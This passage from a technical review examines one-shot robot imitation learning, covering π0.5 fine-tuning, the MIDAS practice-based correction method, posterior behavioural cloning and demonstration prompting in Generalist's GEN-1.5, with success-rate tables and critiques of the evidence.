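The fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 4% of attempts on its worst task and 84% on its best. It often approached the right objects in the right order and then failed at a detail, such as gripping the second moka pot when it stood at a different angle than in the demonstration.

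Kowshik and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies more than a good description of the scene, since a small policy given a perfect description never succeeded. That is plausible, but the small policy had to learn from one recording which of 65 to 135 numbers mattered, and many accidental patterns would fit that recording. It was also smaller than π0.5 and lacked its training on images and text, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the robot pretraining contributed.

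A few more demonstrations helped a great deal. Average success rose to 56.3% with three demonstrations per task and 78.1% with five.

### How MIDAS adds practice

To improve on the 33.5%, Kowshik and colleagues use a method called MIDAS (Minimal-Data Adaptation Strategy). It adds two small networks to the cloned policy: a corrector, which changes the policy's actions, and a critic, which estimates how good an action is.

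1. Clone: π0.5 trains on the one demonstration.
2. Freeze: the weights of the cloned policy stay fixed from here on.
3. Warm up: the frozen policy attempts the task, in simulation for the equivalent of about 200 full-length episodes. The corrector learns to reproduce the policy's actions, so that practice doesn't start with random movements, and the critic starts learning from the results.
4. Practise: the frozen policy proposes a chunk of ten actions, the corrector outputs a revised chunk, and the robot executes the revised one.
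5. Improve: for situations it has already met, the corrector generates 16 alternative chunks. MIDAS keeps the eight with the highest estimated value, counting the original proposal as a candidate, and adjusts each in 30 small steps that raise its value. The corrector then trains to output the best result.

The robot receives a reward r of −1 for every chunk until the task is complete, and 0 for the chunk that completes it. The critic Q trains to satisfy:

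Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and chunk, and γ is slightly less than 1. A chunk's value is therefore roughly minus the number of further chunks the robot will need, so a grasp that saves three chunks has a value about three points higher.

A cloned policy that succeeds in 2 to 5% of attempts produces almost only failed episodes to learn from. MIDAS therefore draws a fifth of each training batch from a separate store of successful episodes, which at first contains only the demonstration.

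#### Results in simulation

The table compares MIDAS with other ways of learning from practice after the same single demonstration. Filtered cloning repeatedly retrains the policy on its own successes. DSRL freezes the policy and learns which random starting numbers lead to better actions. DICE-RL, which another group developed at about the same time, also learns corrections with a critic. The figures are percentage success rates, averaged over three training runs.

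| Method | LIBERO-Long | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 33.5 | 22.2 |
| DSRL | 33.5 | 19.1 |
| Filtered cloning | 39.0 | 34.0 |
| DICE-RL | 89.3 | 69.3 |
| MIDAS | 91.2 | 89.3 |

The RoboCasa averages cover three kitchen tasks and leave out a fourth, loading a dishwasher, on which every method scored zero. Including it would lower MIDAS's average to 67%. Most of MIDAS's lead over DICE-RL comes from a single task, making coffee, where DICE-RL averaged 19%. The spread reported for that average matches one run at 58% and two at zero, so the lead is weak evidence that MIDAS is the better method. The evidence that learned corrections help is stronger, because two separately designed methods raised success on LIBERO-Long to around 90%.

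Filtered cloning and DSRL probably did worse because they mostly select among actions that the cloned policy already produces. Kowshik and colleagues examined one critical moment in a LIBERO-Long episode, where both methods took actions close to the cloned policy's and failed, while MIDAS took a very different action and succeeded. This is only one example, but it fits the overall results.

Without the cloning step, success fell to zero because the robot never completed the task during practice and had no success to learn from. Learning also failed when the corrector and critic used an image encoder trained from scratch instead of π0.5's image features, and it took much longer with frozen DINO features. On two of three tasks, π0.5's features worked about as well before it had seen any demonstrations as after it had seen 50. The demonstration therefore seems to matter mainly because it gets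 the robot to attempt roughly the right movements.

#### Results on a real robot

The researchers tested two tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 15 attempts per policy. The success rate rose from 40 to 67% for sorting two blocks into containers, and from 27 to 80% for putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate. The gain in block sorting could be chance, because the 95% Wilson intervals overlap widely (20 to 64% and 42 to 85%). The intervals for the plate task don't overlap (11 to 52% and 55 to 93%).

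Each task took five to six hours of practice and about 350 attempts, and the objects had to be put back near their starting positions after each attempt. This may not save effort compared with recording more demonstrations. In simulation, cloning four more demonstrations gave about three quarters of the improvement that MIDAS did, and recording four demonstrations takes minutes. Practice makes more sense when skilled operators are scarce or when the last few percentage points matter.

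### Where practice stops helping

Kowshik and colleagues also altered the LIBERO-Long scenes after training, mostly using the changes defined in LIBERO-PRO. The table shows success rates (%) in the original and altered scenes.

| Change | Tasks | Cloned, original | Cloned, changed | MIDAS, original | MIDAS, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 10 | 33.5 | 34.7 | 91.2 | 90.2 |
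| New object appearance | 5 | 38.9 | 31.3 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| New shape, same kind of object | 4 | 25.8 | 6.3 | 92.5 | 29.0 |
| Different kind of object | 1 | 37.3 | 0 | 98.7 | 2.0 |
| Two objects swap places | 5 | 38.9 | 0 | 88.7 | 0 |

Rewording and new colours made little difference, apparently because the frozen vision-language model already handled them. New shapes caused failures when they required a different grip. MIDAS still succeeded in 91% of attempts with a differently shaped bowl, which the robot could hold in much the same way, but in less than 3% on the two tasks with a can of soup, which it had to grip differently.

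The zero scores for swapped objects are harder to attribute to missing skills, because the robot had already learned to grip both. Each object was in nearly the same place in the demonstration and the practice, so the policy may have relied on position, as some models in the LIBERO-Plus tests seemed to.

Success declined more gradually when the objects moved shorter distances. On three tasks, MIDAS succeeded in 64% of attempts when the target objects moved by up to 5 cm, 36% at up to 10 cm and 14% at up to 20 cm. A version of π0.5 trained by cloning 50 demonstrations succeeded in 79%, 63% and 25% of attempts at the same distances. Cloning 50 of MIDAS's own successful episodes did not give the same robustness, because those episodes stayed close to the one demonstration.

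Gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice raised average success from 18% to 52% on two tasks with moves of up to 10 cm, without further demonstrations. The policy with 50 demonstrations reached 72%. Widening the range can extend a known movement to more places, but it doesn't teach the robot a new grip.

Most of the tasks are kinds of picking and placing that π0.5's pretraining probably included. Kowshik and colleagues say it is unclear whether one demonstration would help as much with assembly or tool use, where the required movement may be missing from pretraining altogether.

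### Posterior behavioural cloning

Cloning can also make it harder for a robot to improve through later practice, because the cloned policy may leave out actions the robot needs to try. Suppose demonstrators grip a certain handle from the left in 5% of episodes. The probability that none of ten demonstrations shows this grip is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If none does, a policy that matches the recorded frequencies never grips from the left. If a new mug can only be held that way, the robot never tries the grip that works, so it can't learn it from its own attempts.

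Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, change the pretraining to avoid this. In the simplest case, with a limited number of states and actions, ordinary cloning gives action a in state s the probability:

N(s, a) / N(s)

N(s) counts how often the state occurs in the demonstrations, and N(s, a) how often the demonstrator chose that action there. Posterior behavioural cloning instead takes into account every way the demonstrator might behave, weighted by how well it fits the recordings. If there are A possible actions and all behaviours are equally likely beforehand, the average over them is:

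(N(s, a) + 1) / (N(s) + A)

With four possible grips, of which the recordings show only one, the two formulas give these probabilities:

| Times the state was recorded | Method | Demonstrated grip | Each other grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary cloning | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | Posterior average | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | Ordinary cloning | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | Posterior average | 97% | 1% |

The posterior average gives some probability to undemonstrated actions where data are scarce, and it nearly matches ordinary cloning where data are plentiful. Used alone after one recording, however, it would choose an undemonstrated grip 60% of the time, which would spoil many episodes before practice started.

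Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a policy can avoid this trade-off. Their method gives every action the demonstrator might take at least a fixed fraction of the demonstrator's probability, yet performs no worse than ordinary cloning before practice. If that fraction is a tenth, the robot needs about ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a rare action. Ordinary cloning can give such an action zero probability, and they construct tasks on which practising with the cloned policy never leads to a near-optimal policy.

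For robots, whose actions are continuous, the method trains a diffusion policy to produce more varied actions in situations with few demonstrations. The training is still ordinary supervised learning. Reinforcement learning then improved these policies significantly more than it improved policies trained with ordinary behaviour cloning, both in simulation and on real manipulation tasks.

This variety should help most with methods such as DSRL, which depend on the actions the pretrained policy already produces. MIDAS addresses the same problem after pretraining by letting the corrector move away from those actions. But posterior cloning covers only actions the demonstrators might plausibly have taken.

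### A demonstration as a prompt

Given one worked example in its prompt, a language model often continues the pattern without further training. Similarly, a robot policy can be given a recording of the task in its context, the recent input from which it predicts the next action. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) used images, robot states and actions recorded while a person controlled the robot remotely. The policy then carried out new tasks on a real arm, even in arrangements that differed from both the prompt and the training data.

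The best-known recent result is from Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026. The model's 30-second context holds a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, followed by the robot's most recent observations. A person can record the demonstration with a pair of hand-held grippers, without using the robot. The company also prompts the model with demonstrations recorded in simulation and, in some cases, with a person's bare-handed demonstration in front of the robot's cameras.

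Generalist tested ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, pulling a zip and taking money out of a wallet. *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки* (Фокин, 2026) describes a stationary, two-armed robot with the objects on a table. Average success was 59% with one demonstration in the prompt. It rose to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) per task. Generalist gives standard deviations of 10 and 9 percentage points but not the number of trials needed to calculate a Wilson interval.

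The model can also combine prompts. When prompted with separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and added movements that neither recording contained. For the banana and dustpan examples, however, the model was first trained on five minutes of demonstrations with a brush instead of being prompted.

#### Known movements or new ones?

Generalist says prompting is close to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which is consistent with this. The company didn't add the test tasks to the pretraining data, but it also chose them without regard to what that data contained, so similar recordings may well be there. Li reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, is cautiously optimistic but thinks one-shot success depends on how much a task differs from the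 pretraining data.

The 59% also lacks a useful baseline, because Generalist reports no test with an unrelated demonstration in the prompt, or with none. A model may be able to guess what to do with a closed jar on a table, much as the scene alone was sometimes enough for ACT in *The Imitator Game*. Without such a control, it is unclear how much of GEN-1.5's success came from the demonstration.

Generalist says the ability appeared without training aimed at it. The model learned from continuous stretches of work in homes, warehouses and factories, never from recordings with an example spliced in. The company suggests that the model may have learned to continue a pattern after one instance because physical work is repetitive, but it has not established the cause.

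*In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) argues that a demonstration specifies a task much more precisely than words can, and that recent results from Generalist, Rhoda, Skild and Ant Group show conclusively that prompting with demonstrations can scale to general manipulation. But Paxton adds that the ability to learn from such prompts does not seem to arise naturally, as it does in language models, and that developers often have to train for it. GEN-1.5 is an exception if it acquired the ability without such training.

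The evidence for that exception comes from Generalist's own tests, as do the success rates and the evidence of transfer from simulation. Li notes that the company has not published enough detail for anyone else to reproduce the model. Paxton's judgement that prompting can scale is also based largely on results that companies reported about their own systems.

Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (October 2026) makes the broader claim that the company's model, Dream-1, can do unseen tasks on unseen two-armed robots without any demonstration. The company supports this with clips from its own laboratory, partners and beta testers. The simulated clips are hand-picked, so they can't show how often the model succeeds.
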